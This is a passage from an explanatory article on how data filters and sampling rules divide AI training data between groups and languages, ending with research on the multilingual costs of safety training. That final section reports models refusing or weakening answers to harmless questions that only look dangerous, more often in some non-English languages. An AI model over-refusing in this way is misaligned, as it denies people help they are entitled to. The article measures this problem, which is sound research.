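| MetaShift | Animal and background | 73.8% | 78.5% | 58.6% |
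| CelebA | Hair colour and gender | 58.9% | 38.3% | 79.0% |
| CivilComments | Toxicity and identity mentioned | 77.4% | 63.0% | 43.2% |
| MultiNLI | Meaning and use of negation | 60.5% | 46.0% | 46.0% |

Keeping the hardest examples raised the worst group's accuracy on six of the ten datasets, made no difference on one and lowered it on three. Keeping the easiest lowered it on nine. The result is less encouraging for language models, because keeping the hardest examples lowered accuracy for the worst group on the only two text datasets, CivilComments and MultiNLI. A shortage of minority examples may not be the reason, since a random selection with the groups balanced as far as possible also did worse on these two datasets than an ordinary random one.

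Keeping the hardest examples also stopped helping when the selection was very small, below about 10% of Waterbirds and 40% of MetaShift. Dharmasiri and colleagues then took the same number of examples from each group and varied only their difficulty. On the two datasets they tested, the hardest examples gave similar or worse results than random ones, so the number of examples from a group did not alone determine how well the model performed on it. The hardest examples probably include more mislabelled and unusual ones. Leaving out the hardest 3% improved results where small selections had failed badly.

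Some difficulty scores barely change the balance between groups. Scores that measure how far an example lies from typical ones in a model's internal representation were nearly useless for finding minority examples in the more realistic datasets. Selecting by these scores is therefore less likely to remove a minority by accident, but it did not reliably raise accuracy on the worst-performing group.

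An earlier study, *Beyond neural scaling laws* (Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues, 2022), tested difficulty scores on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Every score made the class sizes much less equal, whether the filter removed easy or hard images. When the filter kept 80% of the images, however, accuracy fell only very slightly more on the hardest classes than on the others. The researchers guaranteed each class at least half the images it would have had if all classes had been pruned equally, which may have limited the damage.

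Sorscher and colleagues also found that keeping easy examples works better when data is scarce, while keeping hard ones works better when it is plentiful. They compared whole datasets, not groups within one. If the same holds for languages, it might be best to keep hard examples in English and easy ones in a low-resource language, which a single global threshold cannot do.

### Preference pairs with a small reward gap

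Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on preference comparisons without a separate reward model. A model trained this way still defines an implicit reward for any answer *y* to a request *x*:

r(x, y) = β log [P_after(y | x) / P_before(y | x)],

where the two probabilities come from the model after and before preference training, and β is a constant. An answer has a high reward if the training made it more likely.

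Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, use this reward to find difficult pairs. The gap is

Δ = r(x, preferred answer) − r(x, rejected answer),

and the filter keeps a pair if Δ ≤ τ. The researchers set τ so that 10% of the whole dataset passed. DPO learns more from pairs with small gaps, because a pair's weight in training is proportional to 1 / (1 + e^Δ). This weight is 0.5 when the gap is 0 and about 0.05 when it is 3.

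The filter selects pairs with the lowest signed gap first, so it starts with those where the scoring model favours the rejected answer. Some of these pairs correct the model's mistakes, and others are mislabelled. Suppose the gaps are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 in two languages, but average 2 in the dominant language and 1 in a language the scoring model handles less well. A cutoff that keeps 10% of the pairs in the dominant language would keep 39% in the second. The scoring model would favour the rejected answer in 23% of the selected pairs in the dominant language and 41% in the second. If the second language also has more labelling errors, the filter would increase their share of the data.

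Other methods select pairs with large gaps, which the model separates clearly. Qi and colleagues compare their method with one of these, SDPO. In the same example, a filter set to keep the 10% of dominant-language pairs with the largest gaps would keep only 1.1% of pairs in the second language. A language the model knows poorly could thus gain share or lose most of it, depending on whether a developer keeps small or large gaps.

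These effects on languages are inferences, because Qi and colleagues do not report which languages or subjects their filter selected. The direction of the effects is also uncertain, because the implicit reward is a sum over tokens. A language that the tokenizer splits into more tokens may have a wider spread of reward gaps, with more pairs at both ends.

The evidence of a difference between subjects is better. The table gives the RewardBench accuracy of reward models trained on the selected pairs, both on the reasoning questions and overall.

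| Preference dataset | Reasoning: selected 10% | Reasoning: random 10% | Reasoning: all data | Overall: selected 10% | Overall: random 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 55.3% | 55.9% | 56.2% | 70.6% | 68.8% |
| Skywork | 61.4% | 63.4% | 83.5% | 75.9% | 71.9% |
| UltraFeedback | 69.0% | 68.9% | 70.6% | 73.3% | 70.2% |
| RLHFlow | 69.9% | 75.6% | 77.2% | 75.2% | 73.9% |

The filter beat random selection overall on all four datasets but did worse on reasoning in three. Most of the large drop in reasoning accuracy on Skywork came from using less data, since a random 10% did almost as badly. On RLHFlow, the filter itself seems to have lowered reasoning accuracy by nearly 6 points. It may have removed many reasoning pairs or kept unsuitable ones, and we can't tell which from the accuracy figures. These scores come from RewardBench, which tests only English.

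### Rejection sampling

In rejection sampling, a model generates several answers to each problem and the developer keeps the correct ones as instruction examples. The developer sets no difficulty cutoff, but hard problems still produce fewer examples. With four attempts, a problem that the model solves 80% of the time yields 3.2 correct answers on average, while one it solves 10% of the time yields 0.4. About two thirds of these harder problems yield no correct answers and are left out of the dataset.

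*DART-Math* (2024) measured this effect in a mathematics dataset made by rejection sampling. The original collection had more problems at the hardest of its five levels than at any other. More than half of those hardest problems were missing from the new dataset, where that level supplied only 10.5% of the answers. The models tested could solve more than 99% of a sample of problems if given enough attempts, so they could probably have solved most of the missing problems if the developers had not stopped so early.

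A developer can keep sampling answers until every problem has the same number of correct ones. At a success rate of 2%, each correct answer takes 50 attempts on average, compared with 1.25 at a success rate of 80%. If a model solves fewer problems in one language than in others, collecting the same amount of data in that language would take more computation. *DART-Math* compares levels of difficulty, so applying its measurement to languages is an inference.

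### Prompts that give no training signal

Reinforcement learning can remove hard prompts in a similar way. In a common method called GRPO, a model makes several attempts at each prompt, and a scorer gives each attempt a reward. The training signal for attempt *i* is its advantage:

A_i = (r_i − average reward) / standard deviation.

Training makes attempts with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. If all attempts at a prompt fail, or all succeed, each reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the comparison provides no training signal. DAPO, a method that Yu and colleagues published in 2025, discards such prompts and draws others to fill the batch.

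If a model solves a prompt with probability *p* and makes *G* independent attempts, the chance of a mixed result is

1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G.

| Success rate | Mixed results with 8 attempts | Mixed results with 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 15% | 28% |
| 10% | 57% | 81% |
| 50% | 99% | over 99% |
| 90% | 57% | 81% |
| 98% | 15% | 28% |

Raj, Malik and colleagues (2026) point out in *Outside the Purview of the Reward* that a task's real share of training is proportional to its planned share multiplied by its rate of mixed results. The same calculation applies to languages. *GRPO Beyond English* (2026), for example, describes multilingual training with eight attempts per prompt and languages drawn with equal probability. If such a run had two languages, and each attempt succeeded 50% of the time in one and 2% in the other, the first would supply about 87% of the prompts with mixed results.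 If the success rates later rose to 98% and 50%, the second would supply about 87%.

Filtering once before training is riskier for a language the model handles poorly, because the filter permanently removes prompts that the model fails at the start, even if the model could have learned from them later.

Raj and colleagues trained a model on English and eight Indian languages, but could not work out the real mixture because their logs did not identify the discarded prompts. They report that on an Indian-language task, rewards had a standard deviation below 0.05 for 44% of all prompts, and for 39% of the prompts whose rewards varied. These figures imply that rewards did not vary for about 8% of prompts. This share is fairly low, probably because the task gave partial credit for following some of the instructions. Without a matching figure for English, it does not show whether the languages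 differ.

In the same project's released version, scores for finding answers in a passage rose from 67.2 to 78.9 in English but fell from 36.5 to 17.2 in the Indian languages. The rewards did not check which language the model used, and the share of Indian-language questions it answered in English rose from 8.7% to 91.7%. This is a more likely explanation for the drop than the discarded prompts.

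### Helping a model with prompts it always fails

*LANG* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) states that all-wrong results are a greater problem outside English, but supports this with general evidence of weaker reasoning rather than discard rates. Its method adds hints to mathematics problems, taken from the start of a worked solution in the same language, and shortens them as training continues. The method tracks the share of prompts with at least one better-than-average attempt, separately for high-, medium- and low-resource languages. Hints stop for each group when its share reaches a fixed threshold. Using the same threshold for all three groups therefore gives more help to languages where the model is struggling.

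The table compares this method with GRPO with an added reward for answers in the right language. It shows how often a seven-billion-parameter model both solved a problem and kept to the language of the question.

| Language | Before training | GRPO with language reward | With hints |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 17.3% | 17.6% | 17.9% |
| Thai | 12.7% | 11.2% | 15.3% |
| Bengali | 11.8% | 9.0% | 11.0% |
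| Swahili | 2.2% | 2.5% | 3.4% |

Hints helped in all four languages, but Bengali remained below its starting point and Swahili remained very low. The comparison does not show how much of the benefit came from the hints and how much came from withdrawing them at different times.

Some prompts that a model always fails should be removed, because the translation is unclear or the reference answer is wrong. A developer can check by giving the model the same problem in English. If the model usually solves the English version, the reference answer is probably right, and a speaker of the prompt's language can then check the translation. If the translation is sound, the model needs more training in that language, and discarding the prompt removes an opportunity for it.

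## Dividing a fixed data budget between groups

A cutoff sets the size of each group indirectly, through the scores of its examples. Developers can also choose the sizes directly by deciding what share of a data budget each group gets. The budget is a fixed number of examples, annotations or training tokens.

### Exponent sampling

The most common rule makes a group's share of training proportional to its size raised to a power:

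share of group g = n_g^b / (n₁^b + n₂^b + …).

Here n_g is the number of examples in the group, and *b* lies between 0 and 1. At *b* = 1 the groups keep their natural proportions, and at *b* = 0 they all get equal shares. Many papers give a "temperature" instead, which is 1/*b*. Developers usually set *b* between about 0.2 and 0.7, according to *How Robust is Neural Machine Translation to Language Imbalance* (2022). *UniMax* (Chung, Constant and colleagues, 2023) lists the values used on pretraining text for five multilingual models: 0.7 for mBERT and XLM-E, 0.5 for XLM, and 0.3 for XLM-R and mT5.

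Suppose one language has 1,000,000 examples and another has 10,000, and the developer trains on 1,010,000 examples in total.

| *b* | Smaller language's share | Appearances of each of its examples | Appearances of each example in the larger language |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 1 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 3.8% | 3.9 | 0.97 |
| 0.3 | 20% | 20.3 | 0.81 |
| 0 | 50% | 50.5 | 0.51 |

At *b* = 0.3, the smaller language gets 20 times its natural share, but only by repeating the same 10,000 examples. Training also leaves out about a fifth of the larger language's examples.

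Developers count the examples after filtering, so a filter that removes more of one group's data than another's still affects how the budget is divided. Before testing sampling rules, Chung and colleagues raised the language-identification cutoff for the mC4 corpus from 0.7 to 0.95 in every language. This removed 6.1% of all documents but 86% of those labelled Welsh. At *b* = 0.3, a small language that loses 86% of its examples loses only about 45% of its share of training, but each remaining example appears about four times as often. The researchers found noticeably fewer mislabelled documents after the change, so many of the discarded documents may not have been in Welsh.

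### How many repeats are useful

English has more than 92,000 times as much text in mC4 as Yoruba, the smallest language. With *b* = 0.3 and a budget of a trillion tokens, a model trains on the text of the smallest languages more than 100 times. Chung and colleagues found that heavy repetition eventually made models worse at predicting new Yoruba text, because they had memorised the training text. This overfitting was obvious in the largest model they tested, weak in the next largest, and not apparent in the third largest unless training ran longer.

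Their alternative, UniMax, limits how often any language's data can repeat. It goes through the languages from smallest to largest and allots each an equal share of the remaining budget, unless that share would exceed the limit. In that case, the language gets only the passes allowed, and the rest goes to the larger languages. With a limit of four passes, the smaller language in the example would get 40,000 of the 1,010,000 places, or 4%. UniMax consistently outperformed exponent sampling on a benchmark of questions written by native speakers of several languages.

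In *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026) measured how many times scarce data can usefully be repeated in training. They trained more than 2,000 models with 101 to 805 million parameters. In the main experiments, they mixed a limited amount of German, from 50 million to a billion tokens, with unlimited English. The best number of repeats rose with the length of training and reached 15 to 20. The earlier, widely used limit of about four came from experiments that repeated the whole dataset. In a mixture, the constant supply of new English text delays overfitting.

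Repeated text is still worth less than new text. Sedova and colleagues estimate the value of *r* passes over a dataset as equivalent to

1 + r₁(1 − e^(−(r − 1)/r₁))

passes over new text, where r₁ is a constant fitted to the experiments. If r₁ were 10, four passes would be worth 3.6, 20 would be worth 9.5, and 50 would be worth 10.9. The last 30 passes would add little, and they would take up places that other groups could use.

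Loosening a quality filter can work better than repeating the text that passes a strict one. In one test on English web pages, Sedova and colleagues compared the top 1% of pages by quality score, about 26 million tokens, with a larger set from the top 10%. After 30 billion tokens of training, the larger set gave a much lower prediction error (2.33 against 2.80). A cutoff that suits English may therefore be too strict for a language with little text, even if the scores mean the same thing in both languages. These experiments concerned pretraining, so they do not show whether repeating preference pairs or safety examples 20 times is harmless.

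The timing of repeats also matters. *Upsample or Upweight?* (2024) describes a translation model trained on English with French and Romanian. When the developers strongly favoured Romanian, the language with less data, the model overfitted to it before it had finished learning French. To avoid this, they favoured Romanian early in training and then moved back towards the natural proportions.

### A scaling law for each group

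Exponent sampling does not determine the best *b*. To choose it, a developer needs to know how a group's errors fall as it gets more data, and which groups' errors matter most.

Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, model the error on group *g* as

error_g ≈ σ_g² n_g^(−p) + τ_g² n^(−q) + δ_g.

The first term falls as the group's own data, *n_g*, increases. The second falls as the total data, *n*, increases, because some of what a model learns from one group helps with others. The third, *δ_g*, is the error that would remain with unlimited data. The constants *σ_g²* and *τ_g²* set the size of the first two terms, and *p* and *q* set how quickly they shrink.

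If the budget is fixed, *n* is fixed too, so only the first term depends on how the developer divides the data. Rolf and colleagues show that average error is lowest when a group's share of the data is proportional to

(γ_g σ_g²)^(1/(p + 1)),

where γ_g is the group's share of the population that the model will serve.

If a minority makes up 10% of the population, the groups are equally difficult, *p* is 0.5 and the other two terms are zero, the minority's share is 0.1^(2/3) / (0.1^(2/3) + 0.9^(2/3)), or about 19%. The next table is based on the assumption that a group would have an error rate of 10% if it received the entire budget.

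| Minority's share of the data | Minority's error | Majority's error | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (proportional) | 31.6% | 10.5% | 12.6% |
| 19% (lowest average) | 23.1% | 11.1% | 12.3% |
| 50% (lowest worst-group error) | 14.1% | 14.1% | 14.1% |

The minority should get more than 10% even if the developer cares only about the average, because each group's first examples are the most useful. Under the proportional split, one more minority example would reduce the average error three times as much as one more majority example. The best share for the minority rises with *p*, from about 14% at *p* = 0.2 to 25% at *p* = 1.

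### The value judgement behind each objective

Minimising average error gives each person equal weight. It leaves the minority with twice the majority's error rate, because nine times as many people benefit from the majority's lower rate. The developer must also decide which people to count. A language that the model handles badly will have few current users, so if only they count, the formula will give it little data.

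Minimising the worst group's error gives every group equal weight regardless of size and prioritises the worst-served group. In the example, this lowers the minority's error by 9 percentage points and raises the majority's by 3, compared with minimising average error. The result depends on how the developer defines the groups. Treating the minority's two dialects as separate groups would raise their combined share of the data from a half to two thirds.

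Equalising the errors can take most of the data when one group is harder than the others. If σ² were twice as large for the minority, the minority would need 80% of the data, and both groups would have an error rate of 22.4%. Minimising the average error would give the minority 27% of the data and lead to error rates of 38.6% for the minority and 11.7% for the majority. Few developers would accept either result without asking why the minority's examples are harder and whether a better model or clearer labels would help more than additional data.

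When *p* = 0.5 and groups are equally difficult, exponent sampling minimises average error with *b* = 2/3 and the worst group's error with *b* = 0. But the formula for average error uses each group's share of the population, while developers apply exponents to amounts of text, so a language with many speakers and few web pages would get too little data. Rolf and colleagues also assume that every example is new, so their analysis doesn't cover repeated examples.

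*Gamayun's Path to Multilingual Mastery* (2025), a report on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, states its developers' objective more openly than most developers do. They compared sampling rules by perplexity, where lower scores are better. Lowering *b* from 0.7 to 0.3 improved the scores for both medium-resource languages and for the one low-resource language, which went from 3.55 to 3.22. But it worsened the scores for all four high-resource languages, one of which went from 7.47 to 8.42. The developers decided against giving smaller languages extra weight because they were "more concerned with the high-resource languages".

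### Experiments on five datasets

Rolf and colleagues tested their scaling law on classifiers, not language models. They used five datasets, each with two groups: photographs of animals and vehicles, skin images from older and younger patients, reviews of history and fantasy books, records of online students with more and less education, and census records of women and men. For each, they kept the total number of training examples constant and varied one group's share from 0 to 100%.

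Average error changed little over a wide range of shares but rose sharply in the two image datasets when one group was almost absent. For the photographs, this happened when animals made up less than 10% or more than 80% of the data. The error on each group could vary considerably even where the average was nearly flat. A developer can therefore sometimes greatly reduce the error on one group while raising the average only slightly.

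The researchers also tried giving more weight to a small group's examples during training. This helped most when the group had very little data, but it helped less than a better division of the data would have. The extra weight made the results worse for the book reviews.

The fitted constants support only parts of the worked example. In the photographs, *p* was 0.47 for animals and 0.54 for vehicles, close to the assumed 0.5, and data from the other group made almost no difference. For the other datasets, *p* ranged from about 0.02 to 0.21 and often differed between the two groups, which breaks an assumption behind the formula for the best shares. The estimates were also unstable, because quite different constants could fit the same results.

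Rolf and colleagues then tested whether a small sample could guide later data collection. They drew 2,500 reviews of each genre, fitted the law, and calculated the division that should minimise the error on the worse-served genre. On average, this division achieved a lower worst-group error than equal shares or population shares, without raising the average error. But for a new dataset of 40,000 reviews, the recommended share for one genre ranged from almost nothing to 82%, depending on the sample. The calculation would probably be even less reliable for a developer with a few hundred examples in a language.

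Adding data from other groups can also lower a group's accuracy, which the scaling law does not allow for. The skin images came from several medical studies. Removing the largest study, which supplied 7,401 of the 16,965 training images, raised accuracy on images from the other studies from 0.890 to 0.905, where 1 is perfect.

### When a group's share makes little difference

In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) tried to predict which groups need their own data. They trained models on four datasets: coloured handwritten digits, chest X-rays, skin images and online comments. They then retrained the last layer of each model on sets of equal size, in which one group's share rose from 0 to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points.

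For some groups but not others, accuracy depended heavily on their share of the new data. The chest X-ray model was just as accurate on older patients when it was retrained without any of their images. The skin model was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source when the new data included none from that source. None of three common explanations predicted these differences: how rare the group was in the original training data, how badly the first model performed on it, and how uneven its labels were.

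Alloula and colleagues' latent separation hypothesis is that training on one group also prepares a model for another if the two groups' examples with the same correct answer have similar internal representations, because the model's last layer computes its answer from those representations. If the representations are far apart, each group needs its own examples.

The researchers measured separation by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap. They proved that if this distance is at most ε for each correct answer, then

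|A₁(g) − A₂(g)| ≤ 2ε + |A₁ − A₂|,

where A₁(g) and A₂(g) are the accuracies on group *g* of two models trained on different divisions of the data, and A₁ and A₂ are their overall accuracies. If ε is 0.02 and the overall accuracies differ by 1 percentage point, accuracy on the group can differ by at most 5 points. The theorem works in one direction only. It guarantees that groups with little separation are insensitive to their share, but it does not prove that well-separated groups are sensitive.

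The evidence for that second claim is experimental. In the digit dataset, the model had to classify digits as odd or even. Red and green digits had similar representations, and changing the proportion of each colour had almost no effect. Low and high digits were about twice as far apart, and accuracy on either group fell sharply as its share approached zero. In the real datasets, groups with greater separation also tended to be more sensitive. When the researchers retrained whole models or trained them from scratch, the correlations ranged from 0.33 to 0.93, so separation was sometimes a weak predictor of sensitivity.

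The hypothesis was also useful for two large radiology models. Separation was greatest for features of the imaging, such as the view or procedure, and smaller for gender and ethnicity. Balancing the data by view or procedure raised average group accuracy by 2 to 3 percentage points, while balancing by gender or race had little effect.

The evidence that separation causes the sensitivity is weaker. Alloula and colleagues trained a model to keep its groups closer together, which reduced the distance between them by about 13%. The slope relating accuracy to a group's share fell from 0.01 to 0.00, but it was already very small.

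### Languages close to English and far from it

All of these tests involved choosing between two answers, and Alloula and colleagues leave balancing languages to future work. If the hypothesis holds for languages, a model could do well with a small share of alignment data in a language it represents much like English, because it would learn mostly from the English examples. A language with very different representations would need far more of its own examples, and a developer who gave both equal shares would waste data on the first.

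Experiments on instruction data partly support this. In *English is Not All You Need*, Dhaliwal, Chaurasia and colleagues (2026) trained models with up to eight billion parameters on translated examples of mathematics problems and API calls (structured requests to other software). They compared models trained on English and the test language with others trained on four, six or nine languages that did not include the test language. For Spanish and Japanese, training on six or nine other languages always matched or beat training on the language itself. For Bengali and Swahili, training on nine other languages matched it in 62.5% of cases and never beat it.

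Each language in this experiment contributed the same number of examples, so the total budget wasn't fixed. A model covering nine languages was trained on four and a half times as many examples as one covering two. Each percentage also seems to be based on only eight comparisons, and finding no significant difference between two models doesn't mean that they are equally good.

The pattern does not fit a simple measure of distance from English either. Japanese is unrelated to English and uses different scripts, while Swahili uses the Latin alphabet. Japanese may have done well because the models were pretrained on so much Japanese text. Developers would therefore do better to measure separation in their own model than to rely on language families. They could compare the model's representations of the same requests in different languages, but for open-ended answers they would have to decide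 what counts as "the same correct answer".

Relatedness between languages does matter in pretraining. *ATLAS* (Longpre, Kudugunta et al., 2025) estimated how much training on one language helps or hinders another, across 38 languages. A score of 0 means that adding the second language has no effect, and a negative score means that it hinders. Pairs that shared a script averaged −0.23 and other pairs −0.39, so a shared script reduced interference but did not usually remove it. English was among the five most helpful partners for 19 of the 30 languages in the main comparison. *ATLAS* measured only 80 pairs directly and estimated the rest from other training results.

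A low separation score is a poor reason to collect no data in a language. Translated test requests cannot show whether a model understands local laws, customs or insults that have no English equivalent. Alloula and colleagues warn that people could misuse their results to avoid investing in data for marginalised groups.

### Adaptive language sampling

Developers can also let the shares change during training. Nguyen, Gaschi and colleagues did this in *Online Language Adaptive Sampling for Better Distributed Cross-lingual Gains* (September 2026) for a process they call "realignment". Realignment trains a model on pairs of translated sentences so that a sentence and its translation have similar internal representations. The model then learns a task from English examples only, and the researchers test it in other languages. Realignment in this sense does not involve the model's values or its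 willingness to refuse harmful requests.

Ordinary realignment samples all languages equally. Nguyen and colleagues instead sample a language more often when the model still represents its sentences very differently from their translations. Their more robust method gives each language the score

average loss + c√(ln t / (m + 1)),

where the loss measures the remaining mismatch, *t* is the number of updates so far, *m* is how often the method has sampled the language, and *c* is a constant. The second part is larger for languages that the method has rarely tried, so it keeps checking them. Languages with higher scores get a larger share of the next batches.

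The researchers tested this on XLM-R Large, a 560-million-parameter model, using three language-analysis tasks, including finding names in a text. The table shows average scores by the amount of data available in each language. "New" languages were not in the model's pretraining data.

| Training | High-resource | Medium-resource | Low-resource, known | Low-resource, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No realignment | 75.9 | 77.5 | 55.0 | 43.7 |
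| Equal sampling | 75.0 | 76.9 | 55.9 | 53.1 |
| Adaptive sampling | 75.0 | 77.2 | 55.7 | 54.5 |

Realignment produced most of the gain for new languages, and adaptive sampling added 1.4 points. Across all tasks, adaptive sampling raised the average by about two thirds of a point over equal sampling and did better in 64.2% of individual comparisons.

The results for Gemma 2, a nine-billion-parameter model of the type used in chatbots, were less convincing. Adaptive sampling raised the average by 0.6 points, although scores varied by about 2 points between runs, and won only 51% of comparisons. A fixed selection of 40 diverse languages did better. Adaptive sampling could also favour bad data, because a language with many wrong translations would keep a high loss and keep getting more of the budget.

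If separation does determine how much a language needs its own data, realignment might reduce that need by bringing the language's representations closer to English. Nguyen and colleagues did not test this on instruction, preference or safety data.

### Translating alignment data into Hindi

Dividing a budget differently cannot supply examples that do not exist. The preference dataset in the earlier example has 270,000 pairs but only 270 in each language other than English. Giving all 31 languages an equal share of 270,000 training places would repeat each non-English pair about 32 times without adding any new requests in those languages.

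Translation is the quickest way to add data in a low-resource language. In *Aligning Large Language Models to Low-Resource Languages through LLM-Based Selective Translation*, Paul, Kamath and colleagues (2025) translated English instruction examples and preference comparisons into Hindi. Ordinary translation software can damage computer code, formulas and web addresses, so they told a large language model to translate each request or answer as a whole and leave those parts unchanged. They then trained a four-billion-parameter model, already adapted to Hindi, on 200,000 English instruction examples and varying amounts of translated data.

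| Hindi examples added | Open questions (1 to 5) | Mathematics | Following instructions | Conversation (1 to 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.71 | 30.1% | 44.2% | 3.44 |
| 20,000 | 4.12 | 38.7% | 45.4% | 4.32 |
| 60,000 | 4.29 | 42.2% | 45.4% | 4.30 |
| 100,000 | 4.15 | 40.9% | 46.4% | 4.62 |
| 200,000, unfiltered | 4.18 | 43.4% | 43.8% | 4.43 |

The first 20,000 examples brought most of the improvement, and examples beyond about 60,000 brought little consistent gain. The English data helped too. With 20,000 Hindi examples, the model solved 38.7% of the Hindi mathematics problems with the English data and 29.5% without it. The second term in Rolf and colleagues' scaling law represents this kind of benefit from other groups' data.

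Selective translation beat Google's translation service on all four tests at every size from 20,000 to 100,000 examples. But with 200,000 unfiltered examples, Google's translations did better on three of the four, so the advantage may depend on filtering.

To filter the translations, the researchers had an AI judge score each one on five aspects, such as fluency and accuracy, and kept only those with full marks on all five. A second check compared each translated answer with its request. The two checks removed about half of the selectively translated data. After both instruction and preference training, the model trained on the unfiltered data did slightly better on three tests than the model trained on the filtered data, but worse on conversation. Filtering therefore saved computation but did not clearly improve the model.

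Safety examples had to be translated separately because language models often refuse to translate harmful requests. About 5% of the data was unsafe, and the researchers found these examples with a safety classifier and translated them with Google's service. Without this step, the Hindi data could have lost many of the examples that teach a model when to refuse. None of the four tests measured refusals, so the results do not show how well the translated safety data worked.

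The method also needs a good translator. Paul and colleagues chose theirs partly because human reviewers preferred its Hindi to other models'. Languages with very little text may have no translator of similar quality. Even a good translation of the requests still reflects what English speakers ask about.

### Collecting new data

New data from speakers of a language can cover what translation misses. In September 2026, the Gates Foundation announced a coalition to expand this kind of data collection. The Associated Press' *Gates Foundation aims to make AI accessible to more languages* (2026) reports that the coalition has 60 partners, including Anthropic, Google and the OpenAI Foundation. It also reports the foundation's warning that a model could translate a pregnant Malawian woman's statement that her waters have broken as "thrown away water".

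The coalition wants an estimated 3.4 billion speakers of underrepresented languages to be able to use AI tools in their own language and voice within five years, according to the Gates Foundation's *Ensuring AI speaks everyone's language*. The partners plan to build openly licensed datasets, create benchmarks, turn the data into working tools, and protect privacy and consent. They also promise to invest in local organisations and research.

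The week before, the foundation committed a billion dollars to AI projects in health, education and farming, but that money is not specifically for language data. The coalition's statement sets no target for the number of examples in each language, and it does not mention instruction, preference or safety data. A large collection of recorded speech or web text could help a model understand a language but still include very few examples of when to refuse a request in that language.

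## Safety training across languages: protection and lost helpfulness

Safety training teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests, but it can also make the model refuse harmless ones or answer them less fully. If most of the safety data is in English, speakers of other languages could get weaker protection, less helpful answers, or both. Counting refusals of dangerous requests cannot reveal a loss of helpfulness, because a model that refuses every request would get a perfect score.

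### Safety Cost and Safety Gain

Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Who Pays More for Safety?*, measured both protection and lost helpfulness by comparing each model with a copy that had its refusal behaviour removed. They made each comparison within a single language, so a model's general weakness in Thai, for example, would affect both versions.

Safety Cost measures lost helpfulness on harmless questions that look dangerous, such as how to "kill" a Python process (stop a running program):

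Cost_L = P(the copy without refusals gives the more helpful answer | language L).

An AI judge compared the two models' answers. Their win rates add up to 100%, so a win rate of 50% means the answers were equally helpful on average, not that safety training removed half of the helpfulness.

Safety Gain measures protection on harmful requests:

Gain_L = unsafe answers without refusal behaviour − unsafe answers with it,

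where both terms are percentages of the requests in language L.

Yoon and colleagues tested four open models with 27 to 72 billion parameters in English, Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai. They took 100 harmless questions from each of three benchmarks and translated them, for a total of 1,800 test items across the six languages. The table compares English with the average of the other five languages.

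| Model | Cost, English | Cost, other languages | Gain, English | Gain, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | 50.1% | 50.7% | 22.5 | 20.1 |
| Qwen2.5 | 28.4% | 39.4% | 59.4 | 59.2 |
| Gemma 3 | 17.5% | 36.8% | 78.4 | 77.2 |
| Qwen3 | 57.4% | 47.1% | 72.1 | 69.5 |

Yoon and colleagues report results for 20 combinations of a model and a language other than English. Safety training reduced helpfulness more than in English in 13 of them and added less protection in 14. Both were true in nine, which they call a double penalty. However, the extra loss of helpfulness was large only in Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5, and Qwen3 showed the reverse. The differences in protection were mostly a few points or less, and with about 300 harmful requests per language, they could be due to chance.

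For Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5, the copy gave the more helpful answer less than 50% of the time in every language, partly because removing refusals also made it slightly worse at ordinary tasks. The original model's advantage was smaller outside English. On ordinary instructions that did not look dangerous, this gap between English and the other languages shrank from 19.3 to 6.2 points for Gemma 3 and disappeared for Qwen2.5, so most of it was specific to questions that might trigger a refusal. Some of the gap on those questions came from differences in answer length. When Yoon and colleagues compared only answers of similar length, it fell to 13.3 points for Gemma 3 and 8.0 for Qwen2.5.

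The original models' refusals are simpler evidence, because they do not depend on the altered copies. On the hardest set of supposedly harmless questions, Gemma 3 refused 22% in English, 33% in Korean and 53% in Vietnamese. People could disagree about whether all of these refusals were mistakes, since one question asked how people had made explosives in past conflicts. On the two easier sets, refusals explained less of the lost helpfulness, and the judge more often preferred the altered copy because its answer was more detailed or practical.

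### Two models that differ in a quarter of their data

The developers of these four models have not published all their safety data, so the comparison cannot show whether the way that data was divided among languages caused the gaps. Yoon and colleagues also trained two models themselves, which gives better evidence. Both started from Qwen3-8B-Base, a pretrained model with eight billion parameters, and each received 80,000 examples in a single round of training.

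The two models shared 60,000 of these examples, which were ordinary instructions from Aya, the multilingual dataset that also supplied examples for Olmo 3. The researchers took 10,000 examples from each of the six languages because an English-heavy set could itself have produced a gap between languages. They preferred examples written by native speakers, and where a language had too few, they made up the rest with translated and template-generated examples.

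The two models differed in their remaining 20,000 examples. The control model received more ordinary Aya instructions, again divided equally among the six languages. The other received safety examples, all in English, following the recipe for Olmo 3. Some taught it to refuse harmful requests, and others taught it when to decline and when to answer a request that only looks harmful.

| Examples received | Control model | Safety-trained model |
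|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, English | about 13,300 | 10,000 |
| Ordinary, each other language | about 13,300 | 10,000 |
| Safety, English | 0 | 20,000 |
| Safety, each other language | 0 | 0 |

The researchers then calculated Safety Cost as before, using the control model in place of the copy without refusals. They used 300 harmless questions per language. The next table shows the results alongside those for the released 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model.

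| Language | Cost, matched pair | Cost, released Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|
| English | 57.9% | 57.4% |
| Chinese | 41.5% | 55.6% |
| Vietnamese | 43.8% | 47.0% |
| Arabic | 41.4% | 44.1% |
| Thai | 39.5% | 45.0% |

English lost the most helpfulness in both columns. Yoon and colleagues ran the experiment mainly to check their method, and they take this agreement as evidence that removing refusals did not create the pattern in Qwen3. The experiment used only the Qwen3 family, where the gap is reversed, so it could not test whether removing refusals created the larger gaps in Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5.

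The loss of helpfulness appeared only in English, the language of the safety data. This is surprising, because one might expect English-only safety data to teach careful distinctions in English and crude refusals in other languages. Although ordinary instructions were divided equally among the languages, the safety data did not affect every language equally.

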